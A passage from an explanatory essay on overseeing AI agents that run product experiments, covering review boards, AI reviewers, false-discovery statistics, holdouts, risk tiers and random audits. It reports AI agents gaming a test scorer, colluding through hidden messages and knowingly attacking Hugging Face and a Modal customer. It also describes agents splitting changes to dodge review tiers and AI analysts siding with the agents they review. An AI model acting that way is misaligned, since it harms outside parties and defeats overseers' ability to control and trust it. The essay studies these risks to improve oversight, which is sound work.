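| Publication | Confidential until the trial ends | Public, after OpenAI's redactions | Full report to the company and sometimes regulators; public version may be shorter |
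| If the company disagrees | It decides, and tells regulators why | It decides | It can correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions |

The proposal's strongest feature is that findings would expire. AI systems change within days, so each finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one stopped being true. An auditor might approve an agent that runs experiments on condition that it reaches no more than 1,000 customers a day, and the approval would end if the operator raised that limit.

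Audits still wouldn't replace a monitoring board, which examines the results of a particular experiment rather than the company running it. An operator could have excellent security, honest records and sensible policies while its agent's new checkout page was tricking people into signing up for weekly deliveries. The auditor's continuous checks might miss this, because they would look for changes in how the software behaves, and the page might be working exactly as the agent intended. Auditors could support boards, though, by checking that an operator's riskier experiments have one, that the board gets complete data, and that the operator answers its recommendations.

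### AI models as reviewers

An operator might run too many experiments to find a human board for each. The case for using AI models as reviewers goes roughly like this:

1. Experimenting agents produce results faster than people can read them.
2. Harm can spread while results wait for a reader, or go unseen because nobody reads them.
3. A model can read everything within minutes, for much less than people would cost.
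4. An imperfect review of everything protects people better than a careful review of very little.

METR's investigation supports the first three. Many of its transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A transcript of 2 million tokens would contain about 1.5 million words, which would take a person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take about 65 years of full-time work. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The $400,000 in credits comes to about $300 per transcript.

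The fourth premise is much less certain. METR found that its AI analysts had worse judgment than human researchers and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data when making a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But nobody had enough time, and METR agrees that the investigation would have been impossible without AI.

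Shared errors are harder to address. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. As an analyst, it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, reviewing the case, suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, since other agents had approved the plan.

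Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 percent of harmful experiments. If two reviewers' misses are unrelated, only 1 percent of harmful experiments will get past both, but if the reviewers are copies of the same model, nearly 10 percent might.

An operator can reduce this problem by using a model from a different developer, although models trained on similar text may still share blind spots. Members of human boards also share assumptions. CAST's board did not expect to need its boundary for harm, and most doctors at the time would have agreed. But CAST's board had not helped design the treatment, while a copy of the experimenting agent would be reviewing an idea it might well have proposed itself.

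The operator can also measure how much a reviewer misses by planting known harmful experiments among the real ones. If the reviewer catches all of 30 planted cases, it could still be missing up to 10 percent of similar cases, by the rule of three. Planted cases can only represent harms that somebody has thought of, and a capable model may recognise them as tests. METR found no instance of its analysts deliberately misleading it, but could not rule this out.

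An AI reviewer may also depend on the company it is reviewing. METR relied on OpenAI for the model that analysed OpenAI's agents. The model's cybersecurity filters interfered with the review until OpenAI turned them off. OpenAI also raised the amount of text METR could process each minute tenfold. OpenAI was generous, but a less cooperative company could have crippled the review without refusing anything outright. An operator that runs its own AI reviewer has even more control, because it can choose the model, write its instructions, select what it reads and replace it if it objects too often. A human board member, by contrast, can resign in protest, which would lead people to ask why.

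The best way to keep a reviewing model independent of the operator is to put it under a human board's control. Otherwise, the operator is mostly reviewing itself. The board would choose the model, keep its instructions where the operator can't edit them, and receive data from a separate statistician. This arrangement costs more because the board needs its own computing budget.

Unlike a board, a model in this position could read every message to the grocery service's help desk as it arrives. If a customer reported at three in the morning that they had developed a rash after eating a substitute, the model could pause substitutions at once. Like the agent, it should not be able to restart them. A mistaken restart could send the same product to someone else with the same allergy before anyone on the board has woken up, which is worse than losing a few hours of substitutions to a mistaken pause.

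## Thousands of experiments at once

The grocery service could give every experiment a fixed plan, a valid stopping boundary, a halting rule and an independent reviewer, and still launch more useless changes than useful ones and make its product worse. This can happen because some errors show up only when someone looks at all the experiments together.

Many technology companies already run tens of thousands of A/B tests a year, according to *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022). *Treatment Effect Detection with Controlled FDR under Dependence for Large-Scale Experiments* (2021) describes a company that has more than a billion users in thousands of simultaneous experiments. People had to think of most of these experiments, which limited how many a company could run. An agent largely removes that limit.

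### More false successes than real ones

Suppose an agent runs 1,000 experiments. Fifty of the changes it tests are real improvements, and the other 950 do nothing. Each experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5 percent chance of declaring an improvement where there is none. On average, the agent will find 40 of the real improvements and declare about 48 false ones. About 54 percent of the improvements it declares will be false, even though every test worked as designed.

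The 5 percent is the share of useless changes that pass the test. An operator deciding what to launch needs to know the share of passing changes that are useless, which also depends on how many of the ideas were good. If p is the share of changes that work and α is the false positive rate, then

share of successes that are false = (1 − p) × α / ((1 − p) × α + p × power)

where power is the chance of detecting a real improvement. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) gives an example in which 30 percent of changes work and the power is 85 percent, so about 12 percent of successes are false. If only 1 percent of changes work and the power is 80 percent, 86 percent of successes are false.

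Real companies fall somewhere in between. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) estimates that 22 percent of significant improvements are false at a typical company, where about 10 percent of ideas succeed. It uses an α of 2.5 percent because it counts only false positives that look like improvements. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly 5,000 effects from the testing platform Optimizely, which estimated that about 70 percent of the effects were zero and that 18 to 25 percent of significant results were false. If an agent tried less plausible ideas than people do, a higher share of its significant results would be false.

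### Two ways to count errors

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. In the example above, it is practically 100 percent. The simplest way to bring it down to 5 percent is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5 percent by the number of tests. Each of the 1,000 experiments would then need a p-value below 0.00005.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of declared successes that are false. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. For a 5 percent rate and 1,000 tests, it compares the first p-value with 0.00005, the second with 0.0001, the third with 0.00015 and so on. It finds the last p-value at or below its threshold and accepts that result and every one before it.

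The table shows what each rule would do on average with the same 1,000 experiments, assuming that chance fluctuations are normally distributed.

| Rule | Real improvements found | False successes | Share of successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test for each experiment | 40 | 48 | 54% |
| False discovery rate of 20% | 25 | 6 | 19% |
| False discovery rate of 5% | 11 | 0.6 | 5% |
| Family-wise error rate of 5% | 4 | 0.05 | 1% |
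| 5% test, then a second test of each winner on new people | 32 | 2.4 | 7% |

The Bonferroni correction misses 46 of the 50 real improvements. To get back to 80 percent power, each experiment would need about 3.6 times as many people. Testing the winners again takes far fewer people, adding about 88 experiments to the original 1,000, and removes nearly all the false successes. However, it puts a second group of people through each winning change.

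Robertson and Wason (2018) say in *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* that controlling the family-wise error rate is most appropriate when a single error would make the whole conclusion wrong, as when a trial picks one drug to take forward. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a search for as many leads as possible, with a follow-up study to check them.

Schultzberg prefers the family-wise rate for software too, because each false positive leads a team to launch a feature that does nothing, and other teams' good launches don't reduce that team's loss. But the correction he recommends covers only the metrics within one experiment. With two success metrics and ten guardrail metrics, he would divide the 5 percent by two, since the guardrails can only block a launch. An experiment with one success metric would need no correction, so an operator following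 his advice could still get the 48 false successes. His argument is a good reason to require strong evidence before each launch, which a second test would provide.

The false discovery rate has a different weakness. It counts every error equally, so wrongly concluding that a button colour helps counts as much as a wrong conclusion about allergies. An operator should keep experiments that could seriously hurt someone in a separate, smaller set and control the family-wise error rate within that set.

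### Deciding before all the results are in

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once. An agent gets them one at a time, is meant to launch each winner straight away, and has no fixed number of experiments to run. Statisticians call this setting online testing. The Bonferroni correction can handle it if the operator divides the 5 percent into an endless series of shrinking portions, but later experiments then have almost no chance of reaching significance.

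Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008, sets a budget for false positives. Each test uses up some of the budget, and each discovery restores some. Javanmard and Montanari developed this idea into a procedure called LORD in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015). They believed their paper was the first to guarantee control of the false discovery rate in online testing.

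Suppose an operator wants a false discovery rate of 5 percent. In one version of LORD, the operator can start with 2.5 percent and gain another 2.5 percent with each discovery. The operator divides each of these amounts among the experiments that follow, in shares fixed beforehand. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the next experiment gets half, the one after that a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. An experiment's threshold is the total of its shares.

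| Experiment | From the starting sum | From earlier discoveries | Threshold | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.250% | 0 | 1.250% | 30% | Nothing |
| 2 | 0.625% | 0 | 0.625% | 2% | Nothing |
| 3 | 0.313% | 0 | 0.313% | 0.1% | Discovery |
| 4 | 0.156% | 1.250% | 1.406% | 1.2% | Discovery |
| 5 | 0.078% | 1.875% | 1.953% | 40% | Nothing |
| 6 | 0.039% | 0.938% | 0.977% | 3% | Nothing |

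Experiments 2 and 6 would have succeeded with an ordinary 5 percent test. Experiment 4 succeeds only because experiment 3 did. This follows from controlling the share of discoveries that are false, though it may seem unfair to the ideas behind experiments 2 and 6. Each discovery makes the total larger, so the programme can allow slightly more false ones.

Halving the portion with each experiment would soon leave almost nothing for later ones. The shares that Robertson and Wason use shrink more slowly but start much lower. Without a discovery, the threshold is 0.13 percent for the first experiment, 0.01 percent for the tenth and 0.001 percent for the hundredth. These shares also leave about two-thirds of the starting sum for experiments after the thousandth, so an operator that capped its programme at 1,000 experiments could roughly triple the thresholds.

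An agent could exploit the rewards by running experiments with obvious answers, such as whether customers prefer a working page to a broken one. Suppose it makes 95 discoveries this way. It could then make five false discoveries on doubtful ideas and still have a false discovery rate of 5 percent, even though all its new findings were wrong. The operator should decide which experiments can earn rewards, or at least exclude those with obvious answers.

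The guarantee for this version of LORD also requires independent p-values, which experiments that share a control group don't have. In Robertson and Wason's simulations of up to 1,000 correlated tests, LORD still stayed below 5 percent. SAFFRON, a related procedure that finds more real effects, reached about 8 percent when around 1 effect in 20 was real. AI researchers already use SAFFRON. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes an automated search that generates a sequence of hypotheses about how a change has affected a model and uses SAFFRON to limit the false ones.

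### An analyst that keeps changing

These procedures assume that each p-value is valid, which is harder to guarantee when an AI system does the analysis, because the system can change. Developers edit its instructions, give it new tools and replace the underlying model, and some agents revise themselves. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an agent that was supposed to have a false positive rate of 10 percent. When its developers swapped one Claude model for another, its estimated rate on one benchmark rose from 8.2 to 78 percent.

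Sun and colleagues propose a check they call continual validation. Before a new version of the analyst goes into use, a validator freezes it and runs it on newly simulated datasets in which the right answer is always "no effect." The validator counts how often the version declares an effect and calculates an upper confidence bound on its false positive rate. It approves the version only if the bound is at most 4.52 percent in every simulated scenario.

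An operator that checked every update at the same confidence level would eventually approve a bad one by luck. The validator therefore becomes stricter each time. The allowed chance of wrongly approving update r is proportional to 1/r², so even an endless series of allowances adds up to a fixed total. In the paper's examples, the chance of ever approving a version whose rate exceeds 4.52 percent is at most 0.5 percent. The chance of a false positive in any single decision is then at most

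4.52% + 0.5% × 95.48% = 5%

The guarantee holds only if the real data follow one of the simulated scenarios and the analyst can't tell a simulation from a real study. The analyst also must not learn from one study to the next unless the validator checks each updated version. It must run only once per study, because rerunning it until it finds an effect would be a different procedure with a higher false positive rate.

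Sun and colleagues tested the method on two analysts. One decided whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. The other decided whether to launch features in a shopping app after 14-day experiments. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, acted as the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds, with instructions to increase the analyst's power safely. The researchers repeated the ten rounds 20 times for each of several approval rules.

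With no validation, false positive rates reached 9.8 percent in the drug studies and 18.3 percent in the app experiments. A rule that approved any update that seemed to raise power did even worse in the app experiments, reaching 81.7 percent in one case. With continual validation, the highest rates were 4.5 and 4.4 percent. The analysts still had 82 and 96 percent of the power they would have had if the developer had known each version's error rate.

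In one run, the developer proposed checking the app data every day, which would have raised the false positive rate to 17 percent. The validator rejected the update. The developer then devised a rule, roughly a Haybittle–Peto boundary, that allowed an early launch only for a very small p-value and adjusted the threshold on day 14.

In the simulations, a language model planned the work but fixed code made the analysts' decisions, so the results are weaker evidence about an analyst that writes new code for every study. The method also did less well under conditions it had not simulated. When volunteers in the simulated drug studies dropped out for reasons related to their results, the false positive rate reached 5.8 percent in the worst case, which is still fairly low.

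"Lifetime-valid" applies to each decision the analyst makes, however long the analyst has been evolving, but it does not limit the share of the analyst's discoveries that are false. The version with the two-part launch rule had a false positive rate of 4.3 percent and detected 21 percent of real improvements. At those rates, it would find about 10 real improvements in the programme of 1,000 experiments and declare 41 false ones. An operator would need continual validation to keep the p-values valid, and something like LORD or a second test to account for the number of experiments.

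### Small harms that add up

Useless changes waste money, but slightly harmful ones can do more damage. Sixty percent of the grocery service's customers order again within 28 days, a figure the service uses as a guardrail metric. Suppose its agent launches 200 changes over a year, and each lowers the figure by 0.05 percent of its value. The first launch takes it from 60 to 59.97 percent, which nobody would notice. After all 200, it has fallen by about 9.5 percent, to 54.3 percent, because 0.9995 to the power of 200 is about 0.905.

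Better monitoring of each experiment would not have prevented this. An experiment would need about 42 million customers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the harm from one launch. Comparing the first and last versions of the service would require only about 1,200.

Sun and colleagues refer to research on bio-creep, a similar problem in medical software in which successive approved updates gradually make a product worse. Kuaishou's A/B Agent seems vulnerable to the same problem. It scores guardrail losses one experiment at a time, and Jiang and colleagues multiply each change by a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects their confidence in it. The weighting is reasonable protection against noise, but a tiny loss is almost always uncertain, so it would count for very little each time.

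One remedy is a long-term holdout group, a random sample of customers who keep the old version while everyone else gets the new launches. After six months or a year, the operator compares the two groups to measure the combined effect of everything the agent launched, including harms that took months to appear and harms from changes that work badly together.

Holdout groups have drawbacks. The service has to keep the old version running, and the customers who use it miss any real improvements. They should still get safety fixes, and the service should replace them with a new random group after a fixed time. A holdout group also can't show which launches caused the harm. If 200 launches each did a little, the operator may have to undo a large batch of them.

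An operator can also set a harm budget, a limit on how far the whole programme may lower a guardrail metric. With a budget of 1 percent a year, 20 launches that each lowered the metric by 0.05 percent would use it up. The agent would then have to stop launching changes or find some that raise the metric.

It is hard to know how much of the budget the agent has used. Suppose each experiment measures its effect on repeat orders with a standard error of 0.25 percent, five times the harm from each change. Adding up the 200 estimates helps because chance errors partly cancel, and the total harm of about 10 percent would be 2.8 standard errors from zero. But the service launches a change only if the guardrail metric hasn't fallen significantly, so it has discarded the experiments whose estimates were lowest by chance. The estimates for the launched changes would add up to a fall of less than 6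 percent.

The budget should therefore rely mainly on the holdout group, which has no such bias. With 20,000 customers in the holdout group and many more outside it, the service could reliably detect a 2 percent fall in repeat orders but not a 1 percent fall. A service with fewer customers would need a looser budget or a slower programme.

### Experiments that interfere with one another

Two changes that are harmless alone can do damage together. One experiment might enlarge a banner on the checkout page while another adds a line about delivery times, and on a small phone they push the payment button off the screen. A thousand experiments make 499,500 possible pairs, so nobody can test them all.

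Operators usually prevent risky combinations by giving each customer only one of the experiments, much as AgentX rejects ideas that conflict with a running experiment. But this limits how many experiments can run at once. If each needs 8,600 people, as the refund experiment did, a service with a million customers can run only 116 at a time. Most operators will separate only experiments that affect the same page or decision, and rely on guardrail metrics and the holdout group for the rest.

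Experiments can also interfere through something customers share. In the substitution experiment, the service might send the last carton of oat milk to a treated customer as a substitute. A control customer who ordered oat milk then finds it has run out. The experiment has made the control group's experience worse, which makes substitution look better than it is. The service could randomise whole warehouses instead of customers, but it would then be comparing perhaps 60 warehouses instead of 25,000 people.

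On a video app, the shared resource is attention. Jiang and colleagues note that Kuaishou's business areas compete for a limited number of places in the feed, so improving one can suppress the others. An agent that raises sales of goods might do so partly by taking views from people who post pet videos. If another agent is trying to win those views back, each could report a series of successes while the app as a whole does not improve.

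### Medicine's nearest equivalent

A platform trial tests several treatments for the same disease under one master protocol. It compares them with a shared control group, drops treatments that fail and adds new ones as they become available. RECOVERY, the British trial of Covid-19 treatments whose board refused to show a regulator its unblinded results, is one of the best-known examples. It began in March 2020, and by the end of June it had found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine or the HIV drug combination lopinavir–ritonavir, but had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Of the patients who got dexamethasone, 22.9 percent died within 28 days, compared with 25.7 percent of those who got only usual care. The trial then added other treatments, which the same board monitored.

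Treatments that share a control group can be tested on fewer patients. Five separate trials with 1,000 patients in each group would need 10,000 patients, while one trial with five treatments and a shared control group would need 6,000. But the five results are no longer independent, because if the control patients do badly by chance, all five treatments will look better than they are.

Suppose none of the five treatments works, and each has a 2.5 percent chance of a false success. With separate control groups, the chance of at least one false success is about 12 percent. Sharing one control group lowers that to about 9 percent but raises the chance of two or more false successes from 0.6 to 2.4 percent. An agent that compares every new version of a page with the same control group has this problem too, so several winners in the same week shouldn't count as independent evidence that the programme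 is going well.

Statisticians disagree about whether a platform trial should correct for the number of treatments it tests. *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* (2019) considers when to emphasise the error rate of each comparison and when to emphasise the family-wise rate. Nobody would correct for testing five unrelated drugs if five companies ran separate trials, so it seems odd to penalise a sponsor for sharing a control group. The argument for correcting is that false successes tend to occur together when treatments share a control group. *Online error control for platform trials* (2022) says that confirmatory trials usually use the family-wise rate. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) cites an argument that controlling only the false discovery rate would not comply with current regulatory policy.

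Platform trials make few decisions. Robertson and Wason report that STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial, started with five comparisons in 2005 and had added five more by 2018. RECOVERY was exceptionally fast and reached three conclusions in about 100 days. AgentX ran 100 experiments in three weeks, about 160 times RECOVERY's rate. RECOVERY's board could discuss each drug at length, but a board that tried to discuss each AgentX experiment at length would need to reach about five conclusions a day.

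*Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) adapts the platform trial for AI-generated treatments. A platform trial normally fixes its rules for adding and dropping treatments in the master protocol. The paper's design lets an operator add or drop them at any time, as long as the decision uses only past data. Each treatment has its own anytime-valid test, and an online procedure controls the false discovery rate across all of them. Whenever the set of treatments changes, the system randomises people again, so it compares each treatment only with controls from the same period. In a simulation, the design needed fewer participants than a platform trial to detect as many effects.

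The design handles the statistics at the agent's pace, but it doesn't do the rest of a board's job, such as checking whether a treatment is hurting people in a way the chosen outcome doesn't measure. An operator could keep one board for the whole programme, as RECOVERY did, and have software apply the rules to individual experiments. The board would meet monthly to review the holdout group, the harm budget, the number of experiments and the results of any second tests. It would read individual experiments only when something had gone wrong or the possible harm was serious.

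### How much people can review

Jiang and colleagues say that an experienced engineer often needs several hours to analyse a typical experiment and choose the next settings. At three hours each, 1,000 experiments would take one person about 75 working weeks. Ao, Fang and Xu (2026), in *RecSys Factory*, describe an agent platform at the Chinese company Tencent. They estimate that keeping one business line's pipelines running takes 40 to 80 hours of review a month, or one to two weeks of one person's work.

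On Tencent's platform, a person decides whenever the agent proposes overriding a setting. Ao and colleagues give two reasons for keeping this step. Some of the agent's diagnoses made sense on their own but broke business rules the agent couldn't see. People also rejected proposals for reasons nobody had written down for the agent, such as an upcoming sales campaign. A reviewing model with the same information as the agent would probably have missed these too.

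Reading an agent's full log can take longer than doing the task. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study from the research institute Data & Society, cites a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 29 minutes to read it, and might have answered the question sooner with an atlas.

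For their own fieldwork, Passi and Singh observed and talked to scientists at a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. The laboratory's staff write a task, run the agents on it under fixed conditions, and then examine the outputs and logs. Because the cases come from one team, they show how mistakes can escape a reviewer but not how often.

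In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." The scientists found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

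For another task, classifying the movements of a fly's legs, the same researcher checked a plot of the left and right front legs. They should alternate when a fly walks, so if they didn't, something earlier in the analysis had gone wrong. A check like this takes seconds and catches large errors. But the plot would still look fine if every label were off by one video frame, an error he particularly worried about, which can happen because Python starts numbering at 0 and MATLAB at 1.

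Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing agents makes people worse at reviewing them. Their paper draws on earlier research and proposes remedies, but reports no new experiment. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely. People who stop doing a task themselves gradually lose the skill needed to spot mistakes in it. As agents improve, mistakes become rarer and reviewers pay even less attention.

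Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people judge the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions while its plan is still unfolding. The distinction is fair, but much of their evidence comes from people using chatbots or writing code, and none of it measures how well anyone reviews A/B tests. The general pattern is still plausible. Trial monitoring boards avoid much of the problem because they meet only occasionally, and their members usually spend the rest of their time treating patients or analysing data.

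Some of their remedies would suit an operator's reviewers. Reviewers could write down their own view of a result before seeing the agent's. They could also analyse some experiments without AI, and switch to other work before they tire. The operator could plant known errors, as it could for AI reviewers, and give human reviewers who miss them a break or more training. It could also track whether reviewers are approving experiments faster as the experiments get more complicated. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and managers might use the figures to judge staff. Reviewers who knew that would have a reason to keep each page open longer without reading it.

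### Risk tiers and random audits

If people cannot review every experiment, the operator has to choose which ones they review. It can sort experiments into tiers by how much harm they could do, then audit a random sample of those nobody reviewed. Suppose that each month the grocery service's agent runs 1,000 experiments and the service's one full-time reviewer works 160 hours.

| Tier | Example | Experiments a month | Review | Hours |
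|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Substitutes for missing food | 20 | The reviewer approves the plan and reads interim results | 80 |
| Medium | Size of refunds | 100 | The reviewer approves the plan; software monitors the results | 50 |
| Low | Wording of a button | 880 | Software monitors the results; the reviewer audits 10 at random | 30 |

The tiers put most of the reviewer's time where a mistake could hurt someone badly, which is better than giving every experiment ten minutes. They work only if experiments are sorted correctly. The agent shouldn't sort them, since it could get more approved by describing them as minor. The service could sort them by what a change can affect, putting anything involving prices, payments, allergies or messages to customers in at least the medium tier, however small the agent says the change is.

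An agent could also split one large change into several small ones. A 10 percent rise in delivery charges would need approval, but ten rises of about 1 percent might each look trivial. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting reviewers see related actions as a batch, which would make such a series easier to spot. The tiers should also reflect the total change since a person last approved one.

The random audits are weaker than they look. Suppose 2 percent of the low-tier experiments are harmful in ways the software doesn't detect, which is about 18 a month. Ten audits a month have an 18 percent chance of including at least one of them. Over a year, 120 audits have a 91 percent chance, but by then the agent will have run about 211 harmful experiments, and the reviewer will have looked at two or three of them on average. If the reviewer recognises half of the harmful experiments they audit,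 the chance of finding any in a year falls to 70 percent.

So audits protect very few customers directly. They help estimate how often low-tier experiments are harmful, which nobody would otherwise know. If all 120 audits are clean, the rule of three puts the true rate of harmful experiments below about 2.5 percent, assuming the reviewer would have recognised a harmful one. If one audit finds a harmful experiment, the service can look for others like it and move that kind of change to a higher tier.

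In each audit, the reviewer should repeat the analysis from the raw data, because a summary would not have revealed that one fly represented all the others. Experiments have to be chosen for audit at random after they finish, so that the agent cannot behave differently in the ones it expects someone to check. The service could also give experiments that reached more customers a higher chance of selection.

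The service could instead run fewer experiments. If each needed an hour of review, one person could cover 160 a month, and the agent would have to choose its best 160 ideas from the 1,000. Suppose it is moderately good at this and keeps 30 of the 50 that work. At 80 percent power and a 5 percent false positive rate, it would find 24 real improvements and declare six or seven false ones, compared with 40 real and 48 false if it ran all 1,000. The service would lose 16 real improvements a month, but a person would have read the plan for every experiment. Under the tiers, 880 experiments a month would run without anyone having read their plans.

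## Bystanders and actions outside the plan

A reviewer who read all of the grocery service's plans could still miss harm to people the plans don't mention, or harm from something the agent does that isn't in any plan. Trial monitoring assumes that the people at risk have joined the trial, so somebody counts them, follows them and has normally obtained their consent. It also assumes that the people running the trial roughly follow the protocol. Both assumptions are fairly safe in a hospital, so these problems are usually small there, but neither assumption is safe for an agent on the internet.

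### Persuasion experiments on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Someone who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. To learn how persuasive AI could be in real arguments, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write more than 1,700 comments on the forum between November 2024 and March 2025. They posted the comments from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users.

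The researchers randomly assigned posts to three kinds of AI comment. For one kind, the model saw only the post. For another, it also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from the person's earlier comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In a draft paper, they reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The comparison with human comments was not randomised, because people choose which posts to answer.

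A researcher checked each of the model's comments before posting it, but some published comments still presented the writer as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The model's instructions for guessing users' personal details falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

An ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024. The university later said the committee had called this part of the project exceptionally challenging. The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers posted them anyway. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers also switched to personalised arguments after the review without going back to the committee.

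The moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended. They complained to the university, asked it to block publication, and told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April 2025. The university had given the lead researcher a formal warning, but it considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

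The researchers said in their defence that asking for consent would have ruined the experiment, because people argue differently with a commenter they know is a machine. They also thought society needed to know how persuasive these systems are. Both points are reasonable, but medicine has faced the same problem with unconscious patients. US rules allow some emergency trials without individual consent if the researchers first consult the community the patients will come from and announce the trial publicly. The Zurich researchers could at least have asked the moderators, who might have agreed to a general notice that an experiment would take place sometime that year.

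A monitoring board would have struggled to protect anyone in this experiment. Its main table would have shown the deltas for each kind of comment, and a large effect would have looked like success. The table would not have shown whether anyone was distressed to learn that they had confided in an invented rape victim. The university may have been right that the risks were minimal, but delta counts could not have shown otherwise. The researchers also tracked only the people who wrote the original posts, though many others read the comments or replied to them.

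### Users who are counted but not asked

Ordinary product tests usually meet half of the assumption about participants, because the company knows who saw which version and what they did next but rarely asks for their consent. In January 2012, Facebook spent a week hiding some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 people to see whether this changed how cheerful their own posts were. The effect was tiny. Facebook treated acceptance of its data policy as consent, and the journal that published the results in 2014 later expressed concern about this.

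A board could do most of its job in a test like Facebook's because it could compare the groups. But the operator should stop such a test on less evidence of harm than a clinical trial would require, because Facebook's users, unlike trial participants, had not knowingly accepted any risk and couldn't withdraw from an experiment they didn't know about. The operator should also offer a setting that lets people opt out of all experiments.

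### People whose outcomes nobody records

A board judges most harms by comparing groups, but bystanders don't belong to a group, and often nobody knows how many there are.

Suppose the grocery service's agent promises half of the customers delivery within 30 minutes, and the couriers start to hurry. They have 24 accidents this month instead of the usual 16. Chance alone would produce a month that bad about 4 percent of the time, and icy roads could also cause one. The same couriers carry both groups' orders, so the board can't compare accidents between the groups. It is in the same position as the blinded sponsor, who could see 45 strokes but not which patients had taken the tablet.

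The service could fix this by randomising days instead of customers, so that every courier works under one promise at a time, and by making courier accidents a guardrail metric. This would in effect enrol the couriers in the experiment, so the service should ask them first. But it works only if someone considers the couriers before the experiment starts.

Other bystanders are harder to include. A hurrying courier might knock down a pedestrian. In the substitution experiment, the service excluded customers with registered food allergies, but a customer's flatmate might have an allergy and eat the satay sauce. The pedestrian and the flatmate don't have accounts and wouldn't know that an experiment was involved. The service can accept complaints from anyone and keep records that let a reviewer connect a complaint to an experiment. That might reveal a serious case, but it won't produce a rate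 of harm that a board could weigh against the benefits. Someone has to consider these harms before the experiment and limit what the agent may do, much as an ethics committee would.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The Zurich researchers chose to involve strangers, but OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026 without anyone at the company intending it. The agents were being tested and had not designed the test, but the incident shows how far agents can depart from an assigned task. Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from METR's investigation.

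OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness, and the instructions ruled out other routes. The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be broken into that way, which left many agents with an impossible task. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Within five days, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

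The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. OpenAI was not checking how the agents got each answer, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

The agents got into several private database records and private code repositories at Hugging Face. They also took over a computing environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. Neither Hugging Face nor Modal's customer had agreed to take part. METR concluded that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because it seemed useful and because they tended to help their peers. Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face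 locked out the rest the next day.

OpenAI had already paused some of its tests a few days earlier. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the internal system they used to download software. An investigation found that agents had gained administrator access to the system. OpenAI fixed the weakness, replaced the system and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were using the new system to exchange messages. OpenAI had dealt with the faulty system but not with the agents' behaviour, which a review before the restart should also have examined.

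A monitoring board would have learned almost nothing about this from the test scores, which record only whether an agent passed its task. The scores could even have misled the board, because some agents near the end of their computing budget risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A failure might therefore have been a deliberate contribution to the group.

### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

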